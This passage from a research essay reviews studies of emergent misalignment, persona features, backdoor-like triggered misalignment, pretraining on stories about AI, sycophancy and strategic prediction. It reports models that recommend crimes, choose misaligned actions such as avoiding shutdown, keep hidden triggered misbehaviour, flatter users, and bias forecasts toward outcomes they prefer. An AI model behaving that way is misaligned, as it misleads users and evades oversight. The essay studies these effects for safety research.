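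Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason pretraining may encourage little planning. At each step, the network receives the real previous word, even if it would have chosen the wrong one. A network that fails to prepare for "accountant" still gets the "an" before it from the text, so the failure adds little to its loss. In reinforcement learning, the network has to continue from the words it chose, including its mistakes.

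They also conclude that the planning they found uses different mechanisms for different tasks. This matters because $m$, the altered flood model, can be specified briefly only if it reuses a general planning routine from an honest hypothesis, and a mechanism that chooses between "a" and "an" is too narrow for that.

### Characters that training can select

A network might still have a more general way of describing people. To continue a novel or a forum argument, it has to account for what each writer or character wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining enables a network to simulate a huge range of characters, or *personas*, and that later training mostly refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They describe the ability to simulate personas as a sort of "meta-agency" that works with many different goals and beliefs. If they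 are right, this ability is quite close to what a simplicity prior favours, a shared planner with a list of goals.

Much of the evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers containing insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a misaligned answer rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

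*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in models fine-tuned on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, so the fine-tuning was not merely undoing that training.

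They then compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that splits it into 2.1 million features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, controlled the misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Training on 200 good examples removed the misalignment from the model fine-tuned on insecure code.

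Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when a grader rewarded incorrect answers, although the only feedback was a score. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that the pattern exists before the narrow fine-tuning. They found that a pretrained model's internal activity on a question could predict how aligned its answer would be after that fine-tuning.

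Nadaf tested this more directly on an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model read identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in its internal activity gave a small set of directions that were largely the same across four subjects.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
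| The same, with the reckless-speaker directions removed during training | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed during training | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with the reckless-speaker directions strongly added | 45.4% |

This is good evidence that the structure existed before the model was trained on bad advice. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal may have taken away the model's ability to portray any bad adviser. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast between insecure and educational code in the model's answers. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The expected difference appeared only in the direction of the first training step.

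### Why a bad character is not yet a malign hypothesis

Marks and colleagues discuss the idea that fine-tuning works roughly like Bayesian updating. Each example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose a network starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is honest. An honest programmer produces a certain kind of security hole in 5% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. Each program with the hole then multiplies the odds of malice by

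$$\frac{0.50}{0.05} = 10$$

Three such programs make the odds even, and six make them 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user wants the hole for a security course, both programmers include it, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. These figures are invented, and real fine-tuning is much less tidy, but they explain why nearly identical code could have such different effects.

In emergent misalignment, a malicious character gains weight because it explains the training examples better than an honest one does, whereas no example before the trigger can raise the weight of $m$ relative to $h$. Emergent misalignment therefore shows that training can select a bad modelled agent when that agent explains the data better, but not that a strategic hypothesis can gain weight while it imitates an honest one.

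By the earlier definition, the malicious Assistant is closer to the fraudster than to $m$. The network forecasts what such a character would write, which depends on the character's choices. Unlike the fraudster, however, the Assistant exists only inside the forecast, so there is no independent event that the forecast could get wrong. Users also receive the text as advice. The distinction between modelled and malign agents is important for diagnosing the problem, but it does not protect someone who follows that advice.

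Some versions of the effect do have triggers. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on models that are misaligned only in certain contexts. Diluting the bad data, or training on good data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the original training data. A model can therefore behave well in ordinary tests and still have a hidden exception. These triggers came from the training data, unlike the trigger for $m$.

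### Removing and adding text about AI

If networks learn their characters from text, changing the text should change the characters. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on tasks. Standard alignment training made the models behave safely in chat-like conversations but not when they acted as agents. The researchers removed the broad misalignment by adding documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour.

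In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words, varying the pretraining text between models. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI and of villainous non-human characters, using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents. For two others, they added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action usually offered something that would help with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

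| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would produce the misaligned action 50% of the time, so even the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI had no overall preference for misaligned actions. The reductions in misaligned choices are much more striking. Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the improvement extended to scenarios that the added documents did not cover.

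The advantage also survived further training. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, and the unfiltered model 34%. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

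These experiments changed what a network predicts an AI would do. They didn't change the hypothesis class, because all four models had the same architecture. Proposals to leave out human data altogether don't change the class either. The filtered model still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the covered scenarios, although its training data contained very little about AI.

The results also illustrate the bank-run problem for a predictor such as Scientist AI. A forecast that AI systems will misbehave can come true if the next system learns its role from it. These experiments did not test whether Scientist AI's separation of claims from facts would prevent this.

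### Predicting and acting

Most chatbots go through a further stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared several RLHF models with the pretrained *base models* they came from. The RLHF models were worse at predicting the next word on nine collections of text, including the kinds of conversations their training had prepared them for. They still did worse after both types of model were trained further on the same text.

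The RLHF models had also become very good at predicting their own output. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 of the 100 answers to a prompt. They argue that an agent completing a long task has to limit what it might do later so that later steps fit earlier ones, while a predictor of other people's text has to preserve all the uncertainty about what they might write. The trade-off between acting and predicting might therefore be fundamental, though the evidence came from Llama 2 and OLMo models that are now old.

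*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) studies agents whose training includes predicting what they will observe next. Replacing the correct observations with mismatched ones lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3% to 61.6% relative to correct training, but the agents kept substantial improvements at their tasks. They also considered more possible actions than the base model did and repeated themselves less. Some of the benefit of training on predictions evidently comes from something other than better predictions.

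This concerns how prediction training affects action, so it doesn't refute the trade-off that Li and colleagues found, which concerns how RLHF affects prediction. Their trade-off gives designers a reason to keep a predictor separate from the agents that use it, as Bengio and colleagues propose. It doesn't show that RLHF models predict strategically, because a model that has narrowed its range of outputs will predict other people's text badly whether or not the errors benefit anyone.

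### Looking for a strategic predictor

Flattery is the most familiar case of AI answers that seem chosen for their effect on the reader. Bengio (2026), in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, attributes it to training on human approval, since people often rate text that tells them what they want to hear higher than text that is true.

Most of the evidence on timing supports him. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares base models with their fine-tuned versions and finds that base models almost never give in to misleading cues in a prompt, such as pressure to agree with the user. Qwen's base model is an exception, which makes it a candidate for strategic prediction without outcome training. But a network could learn to give in to cues without planning, by imitating people who agree with each other.

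*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 models through training. The researchers tried to predict which questions would make the finished model give in to pressure. Throughout pretraining, a model's reactions to pressure explained at most 14 percentage points more of the variation than its ordinary answers did. This difference grew only in post-training.

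Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user says they will ask a harmless question about dice if a coin lands heads, and request help with poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The model had to continue the user's message from just before the result was announced. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The pattern held across 50 variants, which swapped the tasks assigned to heads and tails. The base model typically gave the preferred outcome a probability of about 50%.

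This experiment is close to a practical test of consequence-invariance, since swapping heads and tails should not change how likely the preferred outcome is. The base model roughly passed, but the post-trained model failed. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, it may predict that stories will go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may leak into text by other speakers. Only the first would suggest a planner outside the Assistant, and the result does not show that the network compared the effects of possible answers. The result also can't serve as an example of strategic prediction without outcome training, because the base model did not share the bias.

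Forecasts about real events can also be neutral after such training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asked five leading models to predict how well research ideas would work, including their own. On average, a model rated its own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other models rated them (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). A model trying to promote its own ideas would probably have shown a larger difference, unless it was waiting for a more important occasion.

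There appears to be no published example of a network that was never rewarded for outcomes in training but still chooses its predictions for their effects on users. This is mildly reassuring about current networks. Marks and colleagues add that, outside conversations, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do, with no sign of a separate set of goals. But few researchers have searched for strategic prediction in base models, and a hypothesis like $m$ would pass every test that didn't include its trigger.

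Pretraining on current text can also carry the effects of rewards from one generation of models to the next, even if the later models receive no reward themselves. People publish the chatbot answers that they find useful or persuasive, and those answers enter the data for later models. Bengio and colleagues' proposal does not allow a model's deployed answers to feed back into its training, so ordinary base models are an imperfect test of it. A better test would use a base model trained only on text from before chatbots, and ask it for forecasts that could change what people do. Researchers could then swap which outcome benefits a particular group and check whether the forecasts shift toward the outcome that benefits it.
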